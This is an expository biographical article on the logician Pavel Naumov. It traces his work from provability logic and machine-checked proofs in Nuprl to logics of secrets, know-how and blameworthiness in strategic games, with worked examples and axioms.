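# Pavel Naumov: career and work of a logician of knowledge, strategy and responsibility

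## Training in Moscow and at Cornell, and the first papers in logic (1991 to 2008)

Pavel Naumov is a logician who works on knowledge, strategy and responsibility. He is a lecturer in England, where, according to the University of Southampton's page *Dr Pavel Naumov*, he leads research on how people or machines that decide together share responsibility. An older University of Southampton profile gives his training as a diploma in mathematics from Moscow State University and a doctorate in computer science from Cornell University. (A physicist who publishes as Pavel G. Naumov is someone else.)

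### Models, axioms and games

In ordinary propositional logic, the truth of a compound sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. Modal logic adds operators for which this fails, such as "it is necessary that" or "the agent knows that". When it is raining, "the agent knows that it is raining" may be true or false, so a truth table cannot define an operator K for knowledge. Logicians usually interpret K using a model made of possible worlds. The model specifies which simple sentences are true in each world and links two worlds when the agent cannot tell them apart. Kp is true in a world if p is true in every world linked to that world.

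A simple model of an agent in a room without windows has two worlds, one rainy and one dry, each linked to itself and to the other. "K rain" is false in both worlds because both are linked to the dry one. The axiom Kp → p, which means that whatever the agent knows is true, holds in this model for every p. Each world is linked to itself, so anything true in all the worlds linked to it is also true in that world. Without these self-links, the axiom can fail. If the dry world is linked only to the rainy one, then in the dry world the agent is wrongly certain that it is raining, which is reasonable in a model of belief but not in a model of knowledge.

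An axiom is a formula that one may use in a proof without deriving it. A set of axioms and rules is sound if it proves only formulas that are true in every model considered, and complete if it proves all such formulas. Soundness is usually routine to check, but completeness is harder because one has to build, for every formula without a proof, a model in which that formula is false. A logic is decidable if some algorithm, given any formula, always halts and correctly determines whether the formula belongs to the logic.

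Naumov's later work applies these tools to agents, which may be people, companies or programs. In a strategic game, each agent chooses one action at the same time as the others, and the choices determine the outcome. A coalition, which is any set of agents, has a strategy to achieve p if its members can choose actions that make p true whatever everyone else does. On a committee of three that decides by majority, any two members have a strategy to pass the motion, but no single member does.

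"Coalition C has a strategy to achieve p" is again a modal operator, with its own axioms. For instance, if C can achieve p, D can achieve q, and C and D have no members in common, then together they can achieve both. This can fail if C and D share a member. Ann and Bob can pass the motion, and Bob and Carol can defeat it, but the three of them cannot do both, because Bob has only one vote.

### Provability logic in Moscow

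Naumov's first papers were about mathematical proof. Math-Net.Ru's *Naumov, Pavel Gennad'evich* lists three, all in the mathematics series of Moscow University's journal, the *Vestnik*. The earliest, *Modal logics that are conservative over intuitionistic predicate calculus* (1991), is a five-page note on modal logics that add no new theorems to intuitionistic logic, which does not assume the principle "p or not p". The other two, from 1993, are about provability logic, a field in which Sergei Artemov, later Naumov's second doctoral adviser, was also working.

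Provability logic reads the operator □ as "Peano arithmetic proves that", Peano arithmetic being the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Kurt Gödel had shown how to code formulas and proofs as numbers. "p has a proof" thus becomes a statement about numbers, and arithmetic can prove theorems about its own proofs. Artemov and Beklemishev (1993), in *On Propositional Quantifiers in Provability Logic*, set out the axioms of the basic system, GL (after Gödel and Löb):

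- □(p → q) → (□p → □q)
- □p → □□p
- □(□p → p) → □p

The last axiom, Löb's, is easier to understand with a falsehood, ⊥, in place of p. Then □p → p becomes "arithmetic does not prove a falsehood", and the whole axiom becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if arithmetic proves its own consistency, it proves a falsehood. The theorem also means that □p → p, the counterpart of the axiom about knowledge above, cannot be an axiom of GL, even though every instance of it is true. Correspondingly, no world has a link to itself in the finite models for which GL is complete. Gödel's modal system, S4, does contain □p → p, and Artemov (2007), in *On Two Models of Provability*, treats S4 as a second, complementary model of provability.

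Robert Solovay proved that GL captures formal provability exactly, meaning that its theorems are the modal formulas that Peano arithmetic proves no matter which arithmetical sentences replace the variables. He also gave an algorithm for deciding whether a formula is a theorem. Adding the quantifiers "for every proposition p" and "there is a proposition p" to the language makes it possible to state principles that GL cannot express, for example that for any two sentences there is a third that is provable exactly when at least one of them is. Artemov and Beklemishev considered finding axioms for such a logic and determining whether it is decidable to be among the most interesting problems left in the area.

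Naumov proved that Gödel–Löb logic with quantifiers over propositional variables is undecidable, meaning that no program, however slow, can correctly determine for every formula whether it belongs to the logic. The journal received the four-page paper, *Undecidability of the Gödel–Löb logic with quantifiers with respect to propositional variables* (1993), in February 1992. A companion paper of the same year proves undecidability for a language with witness comparison, which can also express which of two sentences has the earlier proof in the numbering.

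Artemov and Beklemishev, whose paper reached its journal five months after Naumov's, worked on a neighbouring fragment. If the quantifiers range only over sentences built from ⊥ and □, the theory is decidable, but the running time of any algorithm that decides it grows faster than every tower of exponentials of fixed height. Adding a single free variable for an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic makes the theory undecidable.

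To prove this, they started from the known result that no algorithm decides which statements hold in all finite partial orders (finite sets with a "before" relation under which some elements may be incomparable). They gave each element i of an order a sentence Cᵢ and built a sentence β such that i comes before j exactly when arithmetic proves "if β and Cᵢ, then β and Cⱼ are jointly consistent". This translates every question about finite orders into one about provability logic, so an algorithm for provability logic would also answer the questions about orders.

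### Machine-checked proof at Cornell

At Cornell, Naumov moved from theorems about provability to machine-checked proofs. According to the Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Pavel G. Naumov* page, he received his doctorate in 1998 for the thesis *Formalizing Reference Types in NuPRL*, with Robert Constable as his first adviser and Artemov as his second.

Nuprl (pronounced "new pearl") is a proof assistant. The user enters definitions and theorems and builds the proofs, while the system checks every step and fills in routine ones. In *Innovations in Computational Type Theory using Nuprl*, Allen, Bickford and colleagues describe two decades of its use for software and for formal theories of computational mathematics.

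Nuprl's language is constructive type theory. A type is a collection of data, such as the integers or the lists of integers, and a proposition is also a type, whose members are its proofs. A constructive proof that for every x there is a y with some property must supply a method for finding y from x. Nuprl can extract that method from the proof and run it as a program. However, as Constable, Jackson and colleagues (2000) point out in *Constructively Formalizing Automata Theory*, fewer theorems are provable constructively. For example, "p or not p" cannot be proved for arbitrary p, because no general method determines which of the two holds.

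A reference type is a type whose values are memory cells. A program can create a cell with a starting value, read it, and assign it a new value, as the textbook chapter *References* in Software Foundations describes. Everyday programming languages have had reference types for decades, but constructive type theory has no obvious place for them, because there a function applied to the same argument always gives the same result. Suppose a cell r contains 0, and f(x) adds x to the contents of r and returns the new total. The first call of f(1) returns 1 and the second returns 2. Proofs in type theory constantly replace expressions with equal ones, and memory cells make that step unsafe.

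Termination is the worse problem. Functions in Nuprl's type theory must halt on every argument. If a program that runs forever could count as a member of any type, it would count as a proof of any proposition. Cells that hold functions allow endless loops without explicit recursion. For example, if a cell r holds a function on numbers, a program can define g(n) as "read the function in r and apply it to n" and then assign g to r. Every step respects the types, but g(0) now calls itself forever. The usual solution is to describe memory explicitly, so that a program takes an input and a memory state and returns an output and a new state. Even then, the definition of what a cell may contain must avoid circularity, since a cell can contain programs that use cells.

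The automata paper, which Constable, Paul Jackson, Naumov and Juan Uribe had in draft by November 1997, gives a better idea of daily work in Nuprl. A finite automaton reads a string symbol by symbol, moves among finitely many states, and accepts the string if it ends in one of certain final states. The Myhill–Nerode theorem characterises the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise. For a given set, two strings are equivalent if, whatever string one adds to the end of both, either both results are in the set or neither is. An automaton for the set exists exactly when there are finitely many classes of equivalent strings, and these classes then serve as the states of the smallest automaton.

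The classes are typically infinite, which makes them hard for a program to handle. Constable and colleagues used Nuprl's quotient types, which keep the same strings as members but treat equivalent strings as equal, so that one string can represent its whole class. They also had to assume that one can decide which strings are in the set, an assumption the textbook version doesn't make. The constructive proof also needs a way to find the states an automaton can reach, whereas the textbook simply refers to them. By the pumping lemma, it is enough to try every string no longer than the number of states.

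That search is correct but very slow, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. *Improving the Efficiency of Nuprl Proofs*, a follow-up on the same library, replaced this proof and a few others with new ones that yield polynomial-time programs. Constable and colleagues themselves reported another defect. Their minimal automaton, run as a program, merely copies the input string and passes it to the original automaton. Extraction guarantees that a program meets the theorem's specification, but this specification did not require the program to minimise anything.

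Naumov next worked on moving proofs from one system to another. HOL is a proof assistant with classical logic, and Schürmann and Stehr, in *An Executable Formalization of the HOL/Nuprl Connection in the Metalogical Framework*, call its logic and Nuprl's fundamentally different. A proposition in HOL is an expression whose value is true or false, while in Nuprl it is a type whose members are proofs, and truth values are distinct from propositions. Doug Howe had already written a translator that carried HOL's theorems into a classical extension of Nuprl. Anyone who used the translated theorems had to trust HOL's checking and Howe's mathematical argument that the two logics were compatible.

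In *The HOL/NuPRL Proof Translator* (2001), Naumov, Stehr and Meseguer translated the proofs as well. Their program turns HOL proofs into proofs in the classical extension of Nuprl, so Nuprl can check them itself. They had earlier proved the translation sound, and because their argument was constructive, it already contained the algorithm. The added safety requires extra computing time when proofs are large and unstructured. Naumov did the first stage of the work at Cornell with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Wiedijk used a similar method for a different pair of proof assistants in *Encoding the HOL Light logic in Coq*.

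### Types and programs in modal logic

Naumov was in computer science at Pennsylvania State University in Middletown by the time of his next papers. His page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Pavel Naumov*, lists five single-author journal articles from 2005 to 2008. Two of them, from 2006 and 2008, are on proof complexity, the study of how long the shortest proof of a formula must be. The 2006 article gives upper bounds for Frege proofs, the textbook kind with axiom patterns and simple rules, when the use of certain patterns is limited. Another article is on the modal logic of deductive closure, the operation that takes a set of statements to everything that follows from them.

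The remaining two papers return to the types of Nuprl within modal logic. If each variable stands for a subset of some universe U, and "and", "or" and "not" mean intersection, union and complement, then the theorems of classical logic are the formulas that equal U whatever subsets one picks. An implication p → q equals U exactly when p is a subset of q or, in programming terms, a subtype of q. *Logic of subtyping* (2006) adds operators for building new types as pairs and disjoint unions.

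Naumov (2005), in *On Modal Logics of Partial Recursive Functions*, first posted as a preprint in 2004, adds an operator for programs. The universe now consists of all words in some alphabet, and each word is both a piece of data and the code of a program. The formula p ▷ q stands for the set of programs that lead from p to q. A program belongs to this set if, for every input in p on which it returns anything at all, at least one of its possible outputs lies in q. (A nondeterministic program may have several.) Three axioms suffice, together with a rule that lets one shrink the input set and enlarge the output set:

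- (p ▷ q) → ((r ▷ q) → ((p ∨ r) ▷ q))
- ⊥ ▷ p
- p ▷ ⊤

Here ⊥ is the empty set and ⊤ the whole universe. Deterministic programs, which have at most one output per input, need one more axiom: (p ▷ q) → ((p ▷ r) → (p ▷ (q ∧ r))). If the only output lies in q and in r, it lies in both. The axiom fails for a nondeterministic program that may return either 0 or 1, because some output lies in {0} and some in {1}, but none lies in both.

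Naumov proved both systems sound and complete. To prove completeness, he takes a formula that has no proof and builds a finite model in which it is false at some world. The model has a three-place relation, which holds when world w, run on world u, may return world v. He then has to turn the worlds into real programs, each of which must react to the codes of the others, and to its own, before any of these codes exist. Kleene's recursion theorem makes this possible, since it allows one to write a finite group of programs that each have access to the codes of the whole group. These programs behave as the worlds did, so the formula fails for real programs too. Unlike the quantified provability logics of 1993, both logics are decidable, because one can search for a proof and for a finite countermodel side by side, and one of the two searches must succeed.

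The axioms reveal less about computation than they may seem to. Naumov noted that the proofs also adapt to much smaller classes, such as polynomial functions, and that the language cannot even express the fact that running two programs in sequence gives a third program. The language becomes more expressive if p ▷ q contains only functions that return a value on every input in p. No such function maps a nonempty set into the empty set, so ¬(p ▷ ⊥) then means "p is not empty", and the fact about composition can be expressed. Naumov left finding a complete set of axioms for this richer logic as an open problem.

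## Teaching at US colleges, the logic of secrets and the logic of knowing how (2009 to 2018)

Naumov next worked at McDaniel College in Westminster, Maryland. *Functional Dependence of Secrets in a Collaboration Network* (More and Naumov, 2010) gives the college's Department of Mathematics and Computer Science as the address of both Naumov and Sara Miner More. More co-wrote eleven of the twelve journal and conference papers that dblp lists for Naumov from 2009 to 2011.

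He still gave McDaniel as his address in *Budget-Constrained Knowledge in Multiagent Systems* (2015), a conference paper with Jia Tao, who became his main collaborator. Another paper with Tao, *Knowledge in Communication Networks* (2015), lists him at Illinois Wesleyan University, but its preprint first appeared in January of that year, so the date of the move is uncertain. He signed that paper Pavel G. Naumov, like the physicist. By 2017 he was at Vassar College in Poughkeepsie, New York, the address given in Naumov and Tao (2017), *Information Flow under Budget Constraints*.

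Many of his other co-authors seem to have been undergraduates, though the title pages don't say so. Brittany Nicholls and Margaret Protzman, for instance, had McDaniel e-mail addresses made up of initials and a number, while More's and Naumov's contained their surnames. Nicholls co-wrote five papers, one of which was a talk at the 2013 meeting of TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge that draws computer scientists, economists and philosophers. According to the proceedings, *Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge* (2013), the committee accepted 18 of 64 submissions as talks. Two of the 18 were Naumov's, and the second was *Epistemic Logic for Communication Chains*, written with Jeffrey Kane. After moving to Vassar, Naumov published *Budget-Constrained Dynamics in Multiagent Systems* (2017) with Rui Cao, whose address was at Illinois Wesleyan.

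### The logic of secrets

In Naumov's work with More, a secret is any piece of information that some party may lack. Two sets of secrets A and B are independent, written A ∥ B, if every combination of values that A can take is compatible with every combination that B can take. Learning the values of A then rules out none of the possible values of B. A functionally determines B, written A ▷ B, if the values of A fix the values of B.

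If a and b are random bits and c is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they are the same, then only four combinations of a, b and c are possible: 000, 011, 101 and 110. Someone who learns that a is 0 cannot exclude either value of b or of c. The same is true for every other pair, so a ∥ b, a ∥ c and b ∥ c all hold. But any two of the bits determine the third, so a, b ▷ c also holds, and the set {a, b} is not independent of c.

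The example also explains the least obvious of More and Naumov's axioms for independence, which they call Exchange:

A, B ∥ C → (A ∥ B → A ∥ B, C)

The comma means union. A ∥ B and A ∥ C alone do not imply A ∥ B, C, as the three bits show, but replacing A ∥ C with the stronger assumption A, B ∥ C is enough. Given any possible values of A, and any values of B and C that can occur together, the values of A and B can occur together because A ∥ B. Since A, B ∥ C, they can also occur together with the values of C.

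Exchange and four simpler axioms, such as symmetry, are sound and complete for independence. Geiger, Paz and Pearl had shown that essentially the same axioms are complete for independent random variables in probability theory. This is a little surprising because the two relations can differ. If b is a copy of a that is wrong one time in a hundred, a and b are far from independent as random variables, but they are independent as secrets because all four combinations of values are possible. Independence of secrets is therefore a weak guarantee for a designer who wants to keep a private.

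For functional dependence, complete axioms already existed. William Armstrong had published them in 1974 for databases:

- A ▷ B, if B is a subset of A
- A ▷ B → A, C ▷ B, C
- A ▷ B → (B ▷ C → A ▷ C)

More and Naumov asked what else is true when the secrets are messages in a network with a fixed layout. Suppose P sends a random bit a to Q. Q splits it into two bits b and c whose exclusive-or is a, and sends both to R over separate channels. R recombines them and sends the result, d, to S. Then a ▷ d, although an eavesdropper who reads only b, or only c, learns nothing about a. Every path from a to d goes through b or c, so b and c together determine d. In general, if every path from A to B goes through a set of channels G, then A ▷ B → G ▷ B. Armstrong's axioms and this one, which they call Gateway, are complete for any given network.

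The proof that Gateway is sound starts with two runs of a protocol that agree on G. It joins the first run on A's side of the gateway to the second run on B's side. The joined run breaks no party's rules, because apart from the gateway channels each party has channels on only one side. It agrees with the first run on A and therefore, by A ▷ B, also on B. On B it is a copy of the second run, so the two original runs agree on B. The axiom is also useful in reverse. If the designers of a protocol for the network above can guarantee that b and c together don't reveal d, they know without further analysis that a doesn't either.

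Independence is much harder to describe with axioms once some secrets are already known. Let a, b, c and d be four numbers whose sum is even. To someone who knows only c, a and b are still independent, but to someone who knows both c and d they are not, because a then reveals whether b is odd or even. Earlier researchers had proved that no finite set of inference rules captures this conditional independence, and that its theory is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether it is a law. Naumov and Nicholls (2013), in *R.E. Axiomatization of Conditional Independence*, gave an infinite set of axioms, each read off a diagram, and proved it complete, which means that a program can list all the laws.

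The same relation appears in game theory. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Two players are interchangeable if, for any two equilibria, some equilibrium combines the first player's choice from one with the second player's choice from the other. This is independence with equilibria in place of protocol runs. *Equilibria Interchangeability in Cellular Games* (Naumov and Protzman, 2014) studies an infinite row of identical players whose payoffs depend only on their own choice and those of their two neighbours. It proves that for every n there is a game in which any two different players are interchangeable unless they are exactly n places apart. A dependence between players a thousand places apart therefore need not show up between closer players.

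### Jia Tao and the price of information

Tao has a first degree from Zhejiang University and a doctorate in computer science from Iowa State University, and is now an associate professor at Lafayette College in Pennsylvania. Tao's earlier home page lists previous posts as a visiting assistant professor at Bryn Mawr College and then an assistant professor at The College of New Jersey. Tao's interests were close to Naumov's before they collaborated. One earlier paper, with Slutzki and Honavar, is about answering queries without revealing secrets.

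Their first joint papers appeared in 2015. *Logic of confidence* (Naumov and Tao, 2015) deals with data that may contain small errors. The usual model of knowledge specifies only whether an agent can tell two worlds apart, and the paper replaces this with a distance between worlds. *Knowledge in Communication Networks* extends Kane and Naumov's modal logic for chains of channels to any connected network. Both systems have a modal version of the Gateway axiom. In its simplest form, if someone who reads channel e can work out a fact about the channels beyond a gateway g, then someone who reads g can work it out too. The completeness theorem for connected networks has a practical use. Given a network and a list of security requirements in this language, either the axioms prove that the requirements contradict each other, or the construction in the proof yields a protocol that meets them.

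Most of the other early papers assign prices to information. In *The Budget-Constrained Functional Dependency* (Naumov and Tao, 2015), the formula A ▷ₚ B means that someone who knows A can learn B by spending at most p on further information. The axioms are Armstrong's with prices added, and the third sums the prices: A ▷ₚ B → (B ▷_q C → A ▷ₚ₊_q C).

Suppose folder b costs $5 and contains a document, and folder c costs $4 and contains a random key as long as the document. Folder a contains the bitwise exclusive-or of the document and the key, which is an encrypted copy of the document. Someone who already has a can learn b for $4 by buying the key, but someone who has nothing can't, because the key alone reveals nothing about the document.

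The proof of completeness was much harder than Armstrong's. It needs, for example, a model in which getting from a to b costs $1 and getting back costs $5. Public-key encryption, which uses different keys to encrypt and decrypt, does not provide such a model because it is secure only against people with limited computing time. The definition of dependence has no such limit, so anyone with the encryption key could try every possible document. Naumov and Tao instead used endless chains of messages, each the encryption of the one before it, placed alternately in the two folders.

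### Having a strategy and knowing which one

Suppose Ann has one attempt at opening a locked safe whose code she does not know. Some code opens it, and she is able to enter any code, so she has a strategy for opening the safe. She also knows that she has one. But she does not know which one it is. Naumov and Tao (2017), in *Together We Know How to Achieve*, begin with a similar case, a fork in the road at which one branch leads to prosperity and the other to death. They use three operators. If p means that the safe is open after the attempt, then

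- Sₐp means that Ann has a strategy to achieve p,
- KₐSₐp means that she knows that she has one, and
- Hₐp means that she knows how to achieve p, or in other words has a know-how strategy.

In the example, the first two are true and the third is false. If the lock works but Ann thinks it may be broken, only the first is true.

A model for this language consists of possible worlds, here called states, in which all agents act at once, and it specifies which states may come next. There may be more than one, but there is always at least one. Write w ~_C w′ if no member of coalition C can tell w from w′. The truth conditions are:

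- K_C φ is true in w if φ is true in every w′ with w ~_C w′.
- S_C φ is true in w if the members of C have actions such that φ is true in every state that may follow w when they take them.
- H_C φ is true in w if the members of C have actions such that, for every w′ with w ~_C w′, φ is true in every state that may follow w′ when they take them.

K_C S_C φ and H_C φ differ in the order of "for every state" and "there are actions". If the code has three digits, there are a thousand states that Ann cannot tell apart. In each of them some action opens the safe, so KₐSₐp is true. Hₐp is false because it requires a single action that opens the safe in all of them, and there is none.

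For a coalition, K_C expresses distributed knowledge, which is what the members would know if they pooled their information. If Ann knows the first digit of the code and Bob knows the other two, neither knows how to open the safe, but as a coalition they do. Naumov and Tao compare this with a panel of experts who meet to work out a plan. The definition assumes such a meeting, so a coalition can "know how" to do something even if its members have never spoken. They left for future research a version with common knowledge, where everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

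The logic has eleven axioms. Four of them are standard for distributed knowledge, and one is Marc Pauly's law that coalitions without common members can combine their strategies. These four connect know-how with the rest:

- H_C φ → S_C φ. A coalition that knows how to achieve φ has a strategy to achieve it.
- ¬H_C φ → K_C ¬H_C φ. A coalition that does not know how knows that it doesn't.
- H_C(φ → ψ) → (H_D φ → H_{C∪D} ψ), if C and D have no members in common. Separate pieces of know-how can be combined.
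- H_C(φ → ψ) → (K_C S_∅ φ → H_C ψ). Here ∅ is the coalition with no members, so S_∅ φ means that φ will happen whatever anyone does. A coalition that knows this can rely on φ in its plans.

Under the last two axioms, even the empty coalition knows how to achieve whatever is true in every state, and nobody can achieve a contradiction.

The axioms imply that a coalition that knows how to do something also knows that it has a strategy to do it. By the second axiom and the laws of knowledge, H_C φ implies K_C H_C φ. The coalition also knows that H_C φ implies S_C φ, because this implication is a theorem, so K_C H_C φ implies K_C S_C φ. The converse is not provable, because the axioms are sound and the safe is a counterexample.

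Because the eleven axioms are complete, any principle about knowledge, strategies and know-how that can be written in this language either follows from them or fails in some model. The earlier system of Ågotnes and Alechina is also complete and combined coalition power with knowledge, but it did not require a coalition to know its strategy, so it has no axioms linking power and knowledge. Completeness is harder to prove for know-how than usual because making H_C φ false requires constructing two states together for each choice of actions, one that the coalition cannot tell from the actual state and a next state in which φ fails.

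The model covers single steps, and its agents remember only what the current state records. Suppose Ann sets the safe's code herself, but the next state does not record her choice. She knows how to reach a state in which she has a strategy to open the safe, but she does not know how to reach one in which she knows how to open it. Naumov and Tao studied agents who remember everything in *Strategic Coalitions with Perfect Recall* (2018).

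Others had studied the same distinction under other names. Johan van Benthem called such strategies "uniform". The closest parallel is the work of Yanjing Wang, a philosopher at Peking University, whose *A logic of knowing how* is dated 2015 in the bibliography of *Uncertainty-Based Knowing How Logic* (2023). Wang's operator takes two formulas and means, roughly, that the agent has one plan that leads from any state where the first is true to a state where the second is true. The system is complete but has no separate operator for knowledge. Fervari, Herzig, Li and Wang later added one, for a single agent who may need several steps.

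In *Distributed Knowing How*, Liu and Wang (2025) describe two traditions, one about individuals and multi-step plans, the other about coalitions and single steps. Their own logic generalises both and drops Naumov and Tao's assumption that a group can do only what its members' individual actions add up to.

### Where the papers appeared

The know-how paper appeared as an extended abstract at TARK in 2017 and in full in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal of the field, in 2018. Until 2016 Naumov had published mainly in logic journals and at specialised conferences such as TARK. He then began publishing at two large general conferences, with his first paper at IJCAI (the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) in 2017 and his first two at AAAI (the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) in 2018. AAMAS is a more specialised conference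 on systems of several agents, and JAIR is the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. The counts below are from dblp's list as of December 2025, so they leave out the AAAI papers of 2026.

| Venue | First paper | Full papers | Extended abstracts | Total with Tao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | 2018 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| IJCAI | 2017 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| *Artificial Intelligence* | 2018 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
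| TARK | 2009 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AAMAS | 2015 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| JAIR | 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are fewer separate results than papers. For example, all three IJCAI abstracts share their titles with journal articles, two in *Artificial Intelligence* and one in JAIR.

Tao is a co-author of 14 journal articles and 13 conference papers, two of which are extended abstracts. Thirteen of these 27 had appeared by the end of 2018, before their first paper on blameworthiness came out at AAAI. In 2025 Naumov and Tao were still publishing in logic journals, in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* and, with Anshika Prajapati, in the *Journal of Philosophical Logic*.

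## Claremont McKenna and the logic of blameworthiness (2018 to 2023)

Naumov was at Claremont McKenna College in California by October 2018, when he and Tao gave the conference tutorial *Knowledge, Strategies, and Know-How* in Tempe, Arizona (Tao and Naumov 2018). He still gave that address on a 2019 paper. Two papers he posted in December 2020 have only "King's College" on their title pages, which could mean the college in Pennsylvania or the one in London. Pennsylvania seems more likely, because the older University of Southampton profile mentions only institutions in the United States before Southampton, where he was by 2022.

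Those two papers extend the approach of the know-how papers to other kinds of knowledge. In Epstein and Naumov's *Epistemic Logic of Know-Who* (2020), an agent knows who committed a crime if a single name picks out the culprit in every state that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. If police know a killer only as the "Night Stalker", whether they know who he is therefore depends on which names count. In Naumov and Ros's *Comprehension and Knowledge* (2020), an agent comprehends an ambiguous sentence if, in every such state, it has the same truth value under all its meanings. Suppose a guard is told that visitors must enter "through door X or through door Y and wear a badge". She comprehends this instruction on days when she knows that door X is shut, because the two readings then coincide.

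Naumov's main project with Tao in these years was a logic of blame.

### Blame in strategic games

In July 2018 a four-year-old boy in Southern California accidentally shot his two-year-old cousin, who died in hospital. Police arrested the girl's grandfather, a convicted felon, for possessing a firearm and for child endangerment. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) begins with this case because the two charges rest on different ideas of responsibility. By having the gun, he guaranteed that he was breaking the law. Nothing he did guaranteed the death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away. Xu had given complete axioms for the idea behind the possession charge in 1998, and Broersen, Herzig and Troquard had extended them to groups. Naumov and Tao wanted axioms for the idea behind the endangerment charge, which they called blameworthiness.

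Their model is a strategic game in which the same actions may lead to different outcomes. A play consists of everyone's actions together with one outcome that may follow. The language has two operators:

- Nφ is true if φ is true on every play of the game.
- B_C φ, "coalition C is blamable for φ", is true on a play if φ is true on it and the members of C have actions such that φ is false on every play in which they take those actions.

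In the shooting case, the grandfather can hide the gun or leave it exposed, and there are three plays: (hide, alive), (expose, alive) and (expose, dead). He is blamable for the girl's death on (expose, dead), because she dies and there is no play in which he hides the gun and she dies. On (expose, alive) he is just as careless, but he is not blamable for a death that did not happen. Because formulas describe whole plays and not only outcomes, blame can also apply to the statement "the gun is exposed", and he is blamable for it on both plays where it is true.

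The results are less obvious with two agents. Suppose Ann and Bob each look after one gate of a field, and the dog escapes unless both gates are shut. The table shows who is to blame for "the dog escapes" on each play.

| Ann's gate | Bob's gate | Dog | Ann blamable? | Bob blamable? | {Ann, Bob} blamable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shut | shut | stays | no | no | no |
| shut | open | escapes | no | no | yes |
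| open | shut | escapes | no | no | yes |
| open | open | escapes | no | no | yes |

Neither Ann nor Bob is ever blamable alone, because shutting one gate doesn't keep the dog in if the other is open. This holds for Bob even when Ann shut her gate and he left his open. Shutting his gate would have kept the dog in then, but he is blamable only if he had an action that would have worked whatever Ann did. As a coalition, they could have shut both gates.

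The logic has eight axioms. N̄φ abbreviates ¬N¬φ, which means that φ is true on at least one play.

- Truth: Nφ → φ and B_C φ → φ. Whatever is true on every play is true on this one, and a coalition is blamable only for what is true.
- Distributivity: N(φ → ψ) → (Nφ → Nψ). If φ implies ψ on every play and φ is true on every play, so is ψ.
- Negative Introspection: ¬Nφ → N¬Nφ. If φ is not true on every play, then this fact is itself true on every play.
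- None to Blame: ¬B_∅ φ. The coalition with no members is never blamable.
- Joint Responsibility: N̄B_C φ ∧ N̄B_D ψ → (φ ∨ ψ → B_{C∪D}(φ ∨ ψ)), if C and D have no members in common. If C is blamable for φ on some play and D is blamable for ψ on some play, then together they are blamable for "φ or ψ" whenever it is true.
- Blame for Cause: N(φ → ψ) → (B_C ψ → (φ → B_C φ)). If φ implies ψ on every play, a coalition that is blamable for ψ is also blamable for φ, provided that φ is true.
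- Monotonicity: B_C φ → B_D φ, if C is a subset of D. Adding members to a blamable coalition leaves it blamable.
- Fairness: B_C φ → N(φ → B_C φ). A coalition that is blamable for φ on one play is blamable for it on every play on which φ is true.

Joint Responsibility holds because coalitions with no members in common can combine their strategies, here to rule out both φ and ψ. Despite its name, Blame for Cause concerns implication, not causes. For example, "the girl is dead" implies "someone is dead", so if the girl is dead, anyone who could have prevented all deaths is blamable for hers.

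The axioms imply that a coalition blamable for φ is also blamable for being blamable for φ. By Truth, B_C φ implies φ on every play. Substituting B_C φ for φ and φ for ψ in Blame for Cause then gives B_C φ → B_C B_C φ. The converse also follows from Truth, so applying B_C more than once is equivalent to applying it once.

The axioms are sound and complete. To prove completeness, Naumov and Tao constructed a game in which each agent acts by naming a formula to veto. If C is blamable for ψ on some play and all its members veto ψ, the rules make ψ false. Under these rules, every unprovable formula is false on some play of such a game.

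### Knowledge and minimal coalitions

The paper leaves a gap, acknowledged at its end, because people can hardly be blameworthy for failing to use a strategy they did not know. Naumov and Tao filled it the same year in *Blameworthiness in Games with Imperfect Information* (2018).

Their example is a self-driving truck whose brakes fail as it approaches an intersection. The driver of a car on the other road can avoid a collision by slowing down if the truck is fast, or by accelerating if it is slow, but she cannot judge its speed. She slows down, the truck turns out to be slow, and they collide. Under the earlier definition she is blamable, since accelerating would have prevented the collision. Under the new one, C is blamable for φ only if C had actions that make φ false in every initial state that C cannot tell from the actual one, which means C knew how to prevent φ. No single action by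 the driver prevents the collision at both speeds, so she is not blamable, but a self-driving car that received the truck's exact speed by radio would be.

Fairness becomes B_C φ → K_C(φ → B_C φ), meaning that a coalition blamable for φ knew before acting that it would be blamable if φ came true.

The new system kept monotonicity, so if the grandfather in the shooting case is blamable, then so is the coalition of the grandfather and any stranger. At first Naumov and Tao defended this as ordinary usage, since people who blame millennials for the decline of American cheese do not mean that no millennial likes it. But in *An epistemic logic of blameworthiness* (2020), they require the coalition to be a minimal one that knew how to prevent the outcome. This removes the stranger, because the grandfather alone could have prevented the death. Ann still belongs to the blamable group when she shuts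 her gate and Bob leaves his open, because the two of them are a minimal coalition that could have kept the dog in.

### Seeing to it

Naumov and Tao (2021), in *Two Forms of Responsibility in Strategic Games*, returned to the distinction between the grandfather's two charges. They wrote ST_a φ for "agent a sees to φ", which is true if two conditions hold:

- φ is true on every play in which a takes the same action as now, in any initial state that a cannot tell from the actual one.
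- φ is false on some play that starts in one of those states.

Without the latter condition, everyone would be responsible for seeing to it that 2 + 2 = 4. The paper defines B_a φ for single agents and, as in 2018, requires the agent to know the strategy.

Firing squads show that the two forms can differ. If all members of a squad fire loaded rifles at once, no member alone could have saved the prisoner, so none is individually blamable. But each knew when firing that the shot made death certain, and that the prisoner might have lived if nobody had fired. In some squads, there are rifles loaded with blanks and the members don't know who has them, so no member knows that firing makes death certain.

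| Execution | Individually blamable for the death | Sees to the death |
|---|---|---|
| One shooter | the shooter | the shooter |
| Squad, all rifles loaded | nobody | everyone who aims and fires |
| Squad, at least one blank | nobody | nobody |

One can still define being blamable in terms of seeing to it, because B_a φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ST_a ¬ST_a ¬φ. This formula means that φ is true and the agent saw to it that the agent did not see to it that φ was false.

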